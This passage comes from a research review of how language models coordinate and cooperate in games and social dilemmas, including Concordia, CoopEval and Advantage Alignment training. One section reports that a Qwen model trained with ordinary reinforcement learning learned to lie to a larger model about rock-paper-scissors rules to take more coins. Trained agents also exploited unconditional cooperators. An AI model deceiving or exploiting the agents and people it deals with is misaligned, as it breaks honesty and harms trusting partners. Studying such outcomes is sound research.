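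This helps reconcile Hayler's results with those of Agashe and colleagues. GPT-4-turbo had a description of the game's conventions, extra steps to catch its mistakes and, in its best pairing, a skilled partner that took words at face value. In the cat-and-dog game, the models had a symbol with no settled meaning and a partner as ready as they were to invent one. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to the difference in results.

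### Partners who can talk it over

Outside games, strangers who are unsure what a signal means can usually ask. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues tested 32 models on a task that allows this in *The Collaboration Gap* (2025). Two models each get a map of the same six-by-six maze with about half the cells hidden, but the two maps together show the whole maze. The models talk freely and must agree on each move. The score is the share of the shortest route they complete, so a pair that stops 2 steps from the goal on a route of 8 gets (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75.

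Most models could solve these mazes alone, even with the information split across two maps. Nearly all did worse when a copy of themselves held the other map. In one conversation, a Grok-3 agent gave positions as row and column, and its copy read them as column and row. The mismatch did not show at first because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in either order. Both conventions are common in human writing, and agreeing on one takes a single sentence.

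OpenAI's o3 opened by setting out a coordinate system, confirming where the pair were and asking its partner for the missing cells. The weaker GPT-4.1-mini explained the symbols on the map but not how it would refer to locations. When these two worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did, because o3 then partly copied its partner's looser style. A single opening message from o3 considerably improved the play of two weak models.

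Pairing models from different developers made cooperation somewhat harder, but performance did not collapse as SAD's did. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini each did better with a copy than with each other, while Grok-3-mini scored high with a copy and nearly as high with partners from other companies. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly objected to a move, Grok-3-mini went back over what each of them could see, and Gemini accepted the correction. Conversation lets models repair misunderstandings in a way that self-play agents cannot when their codes clash, though many of the 2025 models used it poorly. Davidson and colleagues conclude that developers should train explicitly for collaboration, but they did not test whether that training needs conflicting interests.

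### People as partners

Few studies have tested language models with live players, and the results are discouraging, even though people should be among the easiest partners if shared text is what makes coordination possible. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a word game in which a hint should make sense to a teammate but not to an opponent. In its experiments with people, models had a limited ability to coordinate with them or understand what they meant. In games among programs, the models often did worse than simple baselines.

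*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) gave the partners more time. University students played 50 rounds with either another student or GPT-5, taking turns describing an item and picking out the one their partner described. The students did not know whether their partner was a student or GPT-5, and GPT-5 got the same instructions as they did, plus some on how to format its answers. Copies of GPT-5 also played each other. According to the paper's full title, people and LLMs both learn to form conventions, but not with each other.

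This failure differs from the one in the cat-and-dog game, where the players had only one chance. Over 50 rounds, a pair can build a shared shorthand. People did so with other people, and GPT-5 did so with copies of itself, but training on human text evidently did not ensure that GPT-5 could do so with a person.

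## Language models in social dilemmas without special training

In the cat-and-dog game, both players lose if they fail to coordinate, so neither has a reason to exploit the other. In a social dilemma, each player gains by defecting. A language model may have read about the Prisoner's Dilemma thousands of times, but during pretraining it never won or lost anything from the players' choices. If such a model cooperates well without any training on these games, that would cast serious doubt on claim C.

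A low cooperation rate can reflect either a lack of skill or a preference for defecting. A model shows a lack of skill more clearly when it fails by its own standard, for example by losing points it was told to earn.

In an early study, *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata and colleagues, 2025), the models could cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but often became unforgiving after a defection, according to *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). They were also poor at taking turns in a game where each player prefers a different outcome. They did better when the researchers asked them to predict the other player's move before choosing their own, so part of the problem was that they were not using information they already had.

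*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which a group of language-model agents shares a common resource. Most groups overused the resource and failed to sustain cooperation. The agents may not have foreseen that the resource would collapse, or they may have foreseen it and taken large shares anyway.

### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on the 2024 contest that succeeded the one on Melting Pot. Concordia is a simulation in which everything happens in text. Agents write what they try to do, and a game master decides what results, tells the agents what they observe and works out the scores. The contest used five settings:

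- Reality Show: contestants play small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, with time to talk before each decision.
- Pub Coordination: friends want to meet at the same pub but have different favourites, and a pub may be unexpectedly closed.
- Haggling: fruit merchants bargain over prices for several rounds.
- Labor Collective Action: workers decide whether to strike. If enough of them do, the boss comes under pressure to raise everyone's wages, but anyone who keeps working earns a wage in the meantime.
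- State Formation: the elders of two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance, which they must also sell to their own villagers.

Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, such as a memory or a routine for calculations. This kept richer teams from buying an advantage, but it also means the results come from a single small model, which is now old.

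The organisers reused Melting Pot's resident and visitor tests, so an agent was sometimes in the majority and sometimes a newcomer among strangers. The final evaluation had 14 scenarios that no team had seen, with new places, times and group sizes. The strangers followed strategies such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. The leading entries then also played with each other. In the Melting Pot contest, agents could score well at the expense of strangers, but the organisers designed most of these scenarios so that an agent would do well only if it found gains for both sides. In a few, the strangers offered no such opportunity, and an agent had to protect itself.

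Raw scores from different scenarios were not comparable, so the organisers ranked agents by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Elo was designed for zero-sum games, as Tewolde and colleagues note in their work on ranking, and it shows only which agents did better than others. Three other ranking methods put the same three agents at the top, so at least the top three are fairly secure.

The agents' average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Agents came close to 0.9 in one scenario but did poorly in most. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline that the organisers called the rational agent.

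Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills it seemed to require. Five of these labels each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination. Persuasion most distinguished the best agents from the baseline, and the lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

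Most of this looks like a lack of competence. Agents got distracted or lost track of their goals, and the model's output was sometimes irrelevant to the situation. Some agents also made selfish decisions, but Smith and colleagues often attribute even these to the model's limits. Several teams said their agents had scored far higher in the practice scenarios, so some of the agents' apparent social skill had been tuned to those scenarios.

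### Four ways to make cooperation pay

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, tested stronger models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. Every combination of models played four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and the Trust Game. In the public goods game, each of three players keeps one unit or puts it into a pool that grows by half and is shared equally. In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to hand over money and a partner decides whether to share the proceeds.

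The fourth, the Traveler's Dilemma, is less well known. Two players each claim between $2 and $5. If the claims are equal, both receive that amount. If they differ, the player who claimed less receives the lower claim plus $2, and the other receives the lower claim minus $2. Two players who claim $5 get $5 each, but either could get $6 by claiming $4. The same reasoning then favours $3 over $4, and so on down to $2.

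The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. In single games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost always. Defecting followed the instruction, so it isn't evidence of a lack of skill, and it is little evidence of how the models would behave without the instruction. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games, but it was hardly the most skilled of the six at cooperating. In some cases it recognised that one option was better whatever the others did, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

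The researchers next changed the games so that cooperation could pay even for a selfish player. They did this in four ways:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see what happened in the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
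- Mediation: a player may let a mediator choose for it, and everyone knows the mediator's plan in advance.
- Contracts: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. When the game is repeated with a partner who answers a defection by defecting forever, cooperating earns an average of 10 points and defecting earns 7.

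A mediator can work even in a single round. Suppose it promises to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for anyone who delegates alone. Delegating then earns at least as much as any other choice, whatever the other player does: 2 if they delegate, 1 if they defect, and 3 if they cooperate without delegating.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four approaches can support full cooperation in equilibrium if further rounds are likely enough and, for reputation, if the fuller records are available. In practice, how well they worked varied widely. The table scales payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users keep switching to the models that earn more.

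| Mechanism | Average payoff | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | not simulated |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | not simulated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models themselves had to write the mediators' plans and the contracts, then vote on which proposal to use. This was harder than the task of the contract-making agents that learned from scratch, because those agents' designers had supplied suitable contracts. In the public goods game, 94% of the models' contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the Trust Game, most models managed this only 50% to 67% of the time. One good proposal was usually enough, because the other models could recognise it and vote for it.

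The weaker models were less reliable. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 also regularly failed to hunt stag in a Stag Hunt that the researchers added as a check. A player gains nothing by defecting on a partner who hunts stag, so this was a failure of competence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, was sometimes too cooperative with contracts. Its payoff averaged 0.56, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

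Reputation, the mechanism that most resembles dealing with a series of strangers, gave the worst results. The models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. When the partner had just defected, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time. In 58% of cases, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in their reasoning. Some of this caution may be sensible, since a partner's defection may have been a justified punishment. But the fuller records, which could have shown whether it was, made cooperation even rarer.

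### Remembering too much

Showing models more past rounds can do harm even when the partner never changes. Liu and colleagues had seven open-weight models play four repeated dilemmas with copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. They told the models to aim for the highest long-run total and said that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. They varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80.

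Most models rarely cooperated when shown no history. Showing them one or two rounds was often enough to produce high cooperation, but in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the history grew longer. In the other ten, it stayed at 95% or above. The table gives cooperation rates for five of the combinations.

| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
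| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Trust Game | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 89% | 35% | 8% |

Llama-3.3-70B also kept cooperating in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. It came close to doing so in all four games, but no model did. Cooperation in one game is therefore not enough to call any of these models cooperative.

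The decline lowered GPT-OSS-20B's average payoff per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 189 to 114 as the visible record grew from 2 rounds to 80. Mutual cooperation yields 200 per round and mutual defection 100. The model had been told to maximise its long-run total, and its partner was a copy with the same goal. It failed at that goal because it lacked competence, specifically at restoring trust after something goes wrong.

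Liu and colleagues think an occasional defection provokes retaliation, which stays on the record and provokes more. To test whether the record's content mattered, and not just its length, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the Trust Game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. They also paired agents that saw 80 rounds with agents that saw only two. In the Trust Game, the Llama-4-Scout agent with the short record cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner with the long one.

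Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time in the Trust Game if it reasoned first and 100% of the time if it answered directly. But Gemma-3-12B did better in the public goods game when it reasoned. Without reasoning, it earned almost exactly what a group of free-riders would earn in most versions of the game.

### A fair share, whatever the risk

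Some models cooperate steadily for a less reassuring reason. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a game originally designed to represent climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p.

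If every player contributes an equal share of the target, each gives 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, which is 36 units when p is 0.1 but only 4 when p is 0.9. A group should therefore aim for the target only if p is above one half. When p is 0, contributing only lowers a player's payoff.

The researchers tested five models of the kind a company might use to run many agents: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. When each model played with copies of itself, all except Grok contributed about 20 units at every nonzero risk level, from 10% to 100%, and Grok contributed far more. At zero risk, GPT-5.6 Luna stopped contributing, but the other four still gave between 18 and 37 units each.

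Contributing when there is no risk of catastrophe helps nobody, so neither kindness nor fear explains it. Huynh and colleagues call this behaviour a default. It inflates the cooperation rate without requiring cooperative skill or a cooperative disposition.

The original instructions did not tell the players what to aim for. When the researchers added that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude's average contribution at zero risk fell from 21 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from 20 to 1.4. Grok's hardly changed. But Claude and Gemini still gave about 20 units when the risk was only 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted properly to the size of the risk, giving 8 units at 10% and 20 at 90%.

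Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main obstacle. In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which plan would earn more at a given risk. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions in the same experiment hardly changed. A player who dreads losing everything might give those answers and still contribute at low risk without being inconsistent, but would have no reason to contribute at zero risk.

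The models adapted to other players, though crudely. Huynh and colleagues paired each model with five scripted partners who always gave 0, 2 or 4 units. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in its contributions, and the level of risk explained very little. When the partners gave nothing, the target was out of reach from the start. Claude gave about 8 units before this became certain and almost nothing afterwards, which is reasonable for a player still learning how its partners play. Qwen gave 18 units before that point and another 12 afterwards, when they could no longer make any difference.

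Gemini's success with copies of itself was also a poor predictor of its success with other models. Six copies of Gemini reached the target every time by giving exactly 2 units per round. When Qwen replaced one copy, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude or Grok could still reach the target with Qwen because they gave more than necessary.

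Qwen's lapse in the last round may carry over from other games. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy et al., 2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large moved towards defection as the known end of ten-round dilemmas approached. That makes sense in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the climate game the same move lost savings that one more round of ordinary contributions would have protected. In the earlier study, the choice between English and Vietnamese prompts sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

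### Where the behaviour comes from

All these models had been through post-training as well as pretraining, so their behaviour can't be attributed to human text alone. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, tried to separate the effects of the two stages. They compared three published versions of models from seven small open families, with up to 8 billion parameters: one with pretraining only, one further trained on demonstrations of good answers, and one then optimised for people's preferences or another reward. Copies of each version played seven dilemmas for 200 rounds, seeing either the last 2 rounds or the last 40.

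The first column of figures below shows the average change in cooperation, across the six games with a clear cooperative option, when the visible record grew from 2 rounds to 40. The other columns show cooperation rates in two of those games, with 40 rounds visible, as cooperating became less worthwhile. In the donation game, a player gives up some of their own payoff to benefit each of two others.

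| Version | Effect of a longer record | Public goods, high to low return | Donation game, high to low benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | −1.2 points | 60% to 57% | 54% to 54% |
| After demonstrations | −8.1 points | 43% to 34% | 16% to 13% |
| After preferences or reward | −10.9 points | 42% to 31% | 12% to 9% |

Post-training seems to strengthen the harmful effect of a long record, and most of the increase appears once the model has learned from demonstrations. In six of the seven families, a longer record reduced cooperation more after post-training than before. Developers used different training methods, so the comparison does not show which part of post-training is responsible. In one family followed through seven stages, a late round of reinforcement learning on following instructions raised cooperation again, but a longer record still reduced it more than in the pretrained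 version.

In the donation game, the pretrained models cooperated about half the time, whether the benefit to others was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times. With two options to choose from, that looks more like indifference to the payoffs than a disposition to cooperate, which suggests that post-training did not spoil a cooperative disposition learned in pretraining. The pretrained models were more responsive to payoffs in a game where one volunteer is enough to help everybody. They volunteered 81% of the time when the cost was low and 70% when it was high.

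Post-training made the models more sensitive to costs and benefits in most of the games, which is part of competence. But groups of post-trained models earned less on average in the public goods and donation games. Post-training had improved their ability to detect incentives to defect more than their ability to sustain cooperation that would have earned them more.

They also did not consistently cooperate more when future rounds were likely. Liu and colleagues showed all the models identical records and told them either that this was the last round or that another would almost certainly follow. A strategic player has more reason to cooperate in the second case. In the public goods game, cooperation averaged 74% in the last round and 73% otherwise. The prospect of more rounds increased restraint by 15 percentage points in a shared-resource game but lowered claims in the Traveler's Dilemma,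 where higher claims are more cooperative.

Training models to reason may also make them less cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, found that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games and can cooperate less than models without such training. But in a later study by Tewolde and colleagues, including Guzman Piedrahita, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning and Qwen3-30B defected in single games as consistently as the reasoning models. The researchers suspect this is because developers now train nearly all models on examples of reasoning, even those that don't reason before answering.

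Defecting in a one-off public goods game is the best move for a player who cares only about its own points, so better reasoning should lead such a player to free-ride. With a mediator in place, Gemini 3 Flash did about as well with reasoning (0.87) as without it (0.85), and its reasoning now favoured cooperation. Free-riding by reasoning models is therefore mainly evidence about the goals they pursue or infer they were given. The collapse of trust between copies in long games is different, because there reasoning left the model doing it worse off.

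### How much text supplies

The contract results in CoopEval are the best evidence that general training can be enough for models to cooperate. Models from different companies proposed workable contracts, recognised good ones and kept to them, without any training on the benchmark. Agents that learned from scratch in mixed-motive games had not done this without substantial help from their designers. Claim C therefore looks wrong about this part of commitment.

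Training on text may not fully explain these results, since the models had also had extensive post-training. Familiarity probably helped too. The models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or appears so often in the training data.

General training has been much less successful at teaching models whom to trust, when to forgive and how much to give as the stakes change. The narrower reading of claim B assigns the first two skills to mixed-motive games, so a defender of claim C could reasonably point to them. But the failure of models without such training does not show that the training would have helped, and simpler remedies sometimes work. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated with its copy 92% of the time when it could see only the two most recent rounds. Hiding older rounds requires no training, although the model would then lose sight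 of a partner's cheating after two rounds of good behaviour.

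## Training language models on zero-sum and mixed-motive games

If claim C is right, a language model should cooperate better after training on mixed-motive games. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models trained in the ordinary way on three social dilemmas all ended up greedy.

### Three dilemmas

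Two players play each game for ten rounds. The first game is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The researchers called the options A and B and never named the game, so that a model could not recall what it had read about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the second game, Split, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and both know the values. Each player says how many of each item to keep, and if the two claims exceed the supply, the items are divided in proportion to the claims. For example, if ten hats are worth 10 points each to Alice and 1 point each to Bob, Alice gets 100 points when she claims them all and Bob claims none. If both claim all ten, each gets five hats, so Alice gets 50 points and Bob gets 5. The values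 change from round to round, so both players score more in the long run by leaving each item to whoever values it more, even though a player scores the most in any single round by claiming everything.

Trust-and-Split adds communication between the players, who divide ten coins and each privately hold rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players send one message each and then claim coins simultaneously. Afterwards they see both hands and both claims, so they can tell whether the other player lied. Two greedy players average 27.5 points each per round, compared with 50 if both tell the truth and let the player with the winning hand take all the coins.

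### What ordinary training did

The training method, multi-agent GRPO, adapts a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The model plays both sides of several games that start from the same random draw. For each side, the method compares the points earned in one game with those earned in the others. Moves become more likely if this difference, called the advantage, is positive and less likely if it is negative. Each side learns only from its own points.

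In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models initially scored higher than two constant defectors would, but they lost this advantage during training. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly scored higher than greedy players before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to playing greedily.

In Trust-and-Split, the trained models honestly told each other their hands, and then each claimed all the coins. They could still communicate, and their messages gave both of them the information they needed to divide the coins well, but after training they did not use it for a joint gain.

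When each player's reward was instead the sum of both players' points, the same method produced models that averaged 49.9 in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. But these models were easy to exploit. When paired with greedy models, they earned 17.5 points a round and their partners earned 50.6. Melting Pot had shown much the same trade-off in agents trained from scratch, so a language model's knowledge of human life did not remove it.

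### The missing part of the gradient

Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected total reward, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two agents' policies. Ordinary training repeatedly changes θ₁ by

δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁,

where δ is a small step size. The derivative measures how agent 1's reward would change if its own policy changed and agent 2's policy stayed exactly as it is.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. With the payoffs above, agent 1 expects

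1 + 4q − p − pq

points. The derivative with respect to p is −(1 + q), which is negative whatever agent 2 does, so every step makes agent 1 less cooperative. The same holds for agent 2. If the two probabilities always moved together, agent 1 would instead expect 1 + 3p − p² points, which rises steadily from 1 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1. Each agent's own gradient leaves that connection out.

Repeating the game helps an agent learn to cooperate only if its partner already reciprocates. Suppose agent 2 always cooperates after agent 1 cooperates, and defects with probability r after agent 1 defects. If agent 1 defects once, it gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If it then cooperates again, it loses 3r points on average in the next round. With the discount factor of 0.9 that the researchers used for this game, that loss counts as 2.7r, so cooperating earns more only if r is above 0.74. If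 agent 2 retaliates less often than that, agent 1 learns to defect.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models that have not had this training. It counts a model as a strict reciprocator if it cooperates at least 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and at most 10% of the time after its partner defects. Even against a partner exactly at those thresholds, defection would be the better choice here, because it gains 1.6 points now and loses 0.9 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.35 later.

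The fixed number of rounds probably isn't what causes the greedy behavior, since Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on games of fixed length and games of random length.

### Learning with the other learner in view

An agent could do better with LOLA, the method from the concert game that accounts for how an agent's behaviour changes what its partner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for small agents that learn from scratch.

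LOLA assumes that agent 2 is about to take an ordinary learning step of size η, and maximises agent 1's reward after that step. To a first approximation, this changes θ₁ by

δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is ordinary training. The second multiplies how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy shifts by how much agent 1's policy can alter the direction of that shift. For example, let θ₁ be agent 1's readiness to retaliate and θ₂ be agent 2's tendency to cooperate. Agent 1 gains if agent 2 cooperates more, and the threat of retaliation makes agent 2's next step more cooperative. Both factors are positive, so the second term favours retaliation even when it loses agent 1 points in the short term. In a one-round game the second term does not promote cooperation, because the more often agent 1 cooperates, the more agent 2 gains by defecting. To promote cooperation,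 it needs agents whose policies respond to what the other has done.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player scores −1 per round if both always cooperate and −2 if both always defect. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98, while two LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. In separate matches between a LOLA agent and an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent scored −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners, but the LOLA agent scored higher than its partner, so the method does not make an agent generous.

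In another game, players collect coins, and taking a coin of the other player's colour earns 1 point but takes 2 points from the other player. Ordinary learners took whatever coins they could reach. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, but only about 60% when they had to infer the other player's policy from its behaviour instead of reading it directly.

LOLA assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when the partner also uses LOLA, and *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant". The computation LOLA needs also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for a model with billions of them. Researchers therefore looked for ways to influence the other learner with less computation. *LOQA* (2024) does this through the value that the partner places on its possible actions. Advantage Alignment, the method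 that Piche and colleagues adapted for language models, reduces the idea to a small change in the advantage.

Write A₁(t) and A₂(t) for the two agents' advantages in round t. Advantage Alignment gives agent 1's action in that round the credit

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …],

where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. The bracket is positive if agent 1 has recently done better than expected and negative if it has done worse. After good rounds, agent 1 therefore gets extra credit for actions that help its partner, and after bad rounds for actions that hurt it.

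The update rule produces something close to reciprocity. For example, a kind action might have an advantage of −0.3 for agent 1 and +1 for its partner, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values used for the Prisoner's Dilemma. If agent 1's advantage in the only earlier round was +1, the credit is −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.105, and the kind action becomes more likely. If that earlier advantage was −1, the credit is −0.705, and the kind action becomes much less likely.

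### Greedy partners, kind partners and learners

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with this method, eight times for each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperated. Agents that always defected gained an advantage only in the first round. The table shows average points per round in the other two games, with the first player's points first.

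| Pair | Split | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and its copy | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

The trained agents did far better with copies of themselves than greedy agents did with each other, and lost little to greedy partners. They also exploited unconditional cooperators, especially in Split. Someone who wants a faithful delegate may not mind this, but it shows that agents can learn to reciprocate with partners who can retaliate without learning to treat defenseless partners the same way.

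About two of the eight runs ended with the model playing greedily, which the averages don't show. All three attempts to train another model, Olmo 3 7B, on Trust-and-Split failed and produced garbled output.

The harder test was against an opponent that learns. The researchers first used ordinary GRPO to train a Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps of Trust-and-Split, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-OSS. If GPT-OSS held rock and the Qwen model held scissors, the Qwen model would say that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS should therefore claim fewer coins. GPT-OSS accepted this and used its reasoning for arithmetic. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, the same thing happened after about 150 steps.

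Ordinary training can teach a model to lie when its partner is gullible and cannot learn from being cheated. But a new model trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because cooperation earned more reward than any other strategy.

This is the best evidence so far for the narrower reading of claim B, about skills such as trust and punishment. A small model trained on a dilemma resisted an exploiter that fooled GPT-OSS, a much larger model without that training. Simple instructions to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games. The comparison with GPT-OSS is uneven, though, because the Advantage Alignment agent had played Trust-and-Split throughout its training, while GPT-OSS was given the rules only in a prompt and had little room to reason about them. More reasoning, or a warning to check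 the other player's claims, might have closed much of the gap.

Some of the partners were unfamiliar, which is uncommon in self-play experiments. But the researchers never paired agents from two separate Advantage Alignment runs, so they could not detect the kind of private conventions that sharply lowered Hanabi scores. They also trained a separate agent for each game and did not test whether reciprocity learned in the game with coins transferred to the game with hats.

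The greedy runs are harder to reconcile with Claim C. Whether a Qwen model became greedy, unconditionally cooperative or reciprocal depended on whose points counted and whether the update took account of the other learner. The games, the starting model and most of the training procedure were the same. When the researchers set β to 0 and changed nothing else, every run became greedy. As in Melting Pot, training in a mixed-motive game was not enough to teach cooperation, and here it even removed cooperation that the models had from their general training.

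The ability to influence another learner does not guarantee a good outcome for both. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents steered other learners towards mutually beneficial play in Stag Hunt and a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the standard repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they steered the other learners towards whatever gave the influencing agent the highest reward.

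### A pool of strangers

Varied training partners made agents more adaptable in Overcooked, and they may also make agents more cooperative in a dilemma. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models to play a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing each move based on the whole game so far. Each agent played half its games with another learner and half with randomly drawn fixed strategies, and it was not told which kind of partner it had. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

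The agents learned to cooperate with each other, even under a standard reinforcement learning method with no LOLA-like term. They ended in mutual defection when they trained only with another learner, or when they trained with the mixed pool but were told who their partner was.

Weis and colleagues explain this in steps and tested each one:

1. With a random partner of unknown type, an agent earns more if it works out the partner's strategy during the game and adapts to it.
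2. An adaptable agent is open to extortion. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to behave in a way that made cooperation the first agent's best reply, while keeping the larger share for itself.
3. When two extortionate agents met, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Further training reinforced this until both cooperated.

This route to cooperation doesn't require access to the partner's rewards, unlike Advantage Alignment, which uses them during training. It also explains why naming the partner hurt cooperation. An agent that knows what it is facing doesn't need to work that out during play, so it doesn't learn to adapt to its partner, which leaves the partner no way to extort it.

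Variety among training partners is probably not enough on its own. Piche and colleagues had their models play half their games against earlier versions of themselves, and without the Advantage Alignment term they still became greedy. Past versions of a model that is becoming greedy may all be fairly similar, whereas a random pool contains partners that reward very different behaviour. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also differ in model size, number of rounds and much else. Weis and colleagues expect their result to carry over to large language models, which already adapt to what they read in a prompt, but they did not train any.

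*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) also seeks a way for an agent that learns only from its own reward to sustain cooperation, resist exploitation and get a defector to cooperate.

### Rewarding the skill itself

Another option is to reward social skill directly instead of relying on game scores to produce it. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) does this for SOTOPIA, a benchmark of role-played social situations. It is hard to tell from the result of a whole conversation which remarks helped, so the method divides the credit among the agent's individual remarks. It also combines several measures of success, which makes it harder for the agent to raise its reward without behaving better. The trained models achieved the best results on the benchmark at the time. The paper leaves negotiation as a future application, so a good SOTOPIA score is weak evidence about how a model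 would handle a partner who gains by cheating it.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards for winning with rewards for specific skills. In social deduction games such as Werewolf and Avalon, some players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the rest try to identify them through discussion and votes. These games involve competition between groups, which Dafoe and colleagues had suggested might be a good way to learn cooperation.

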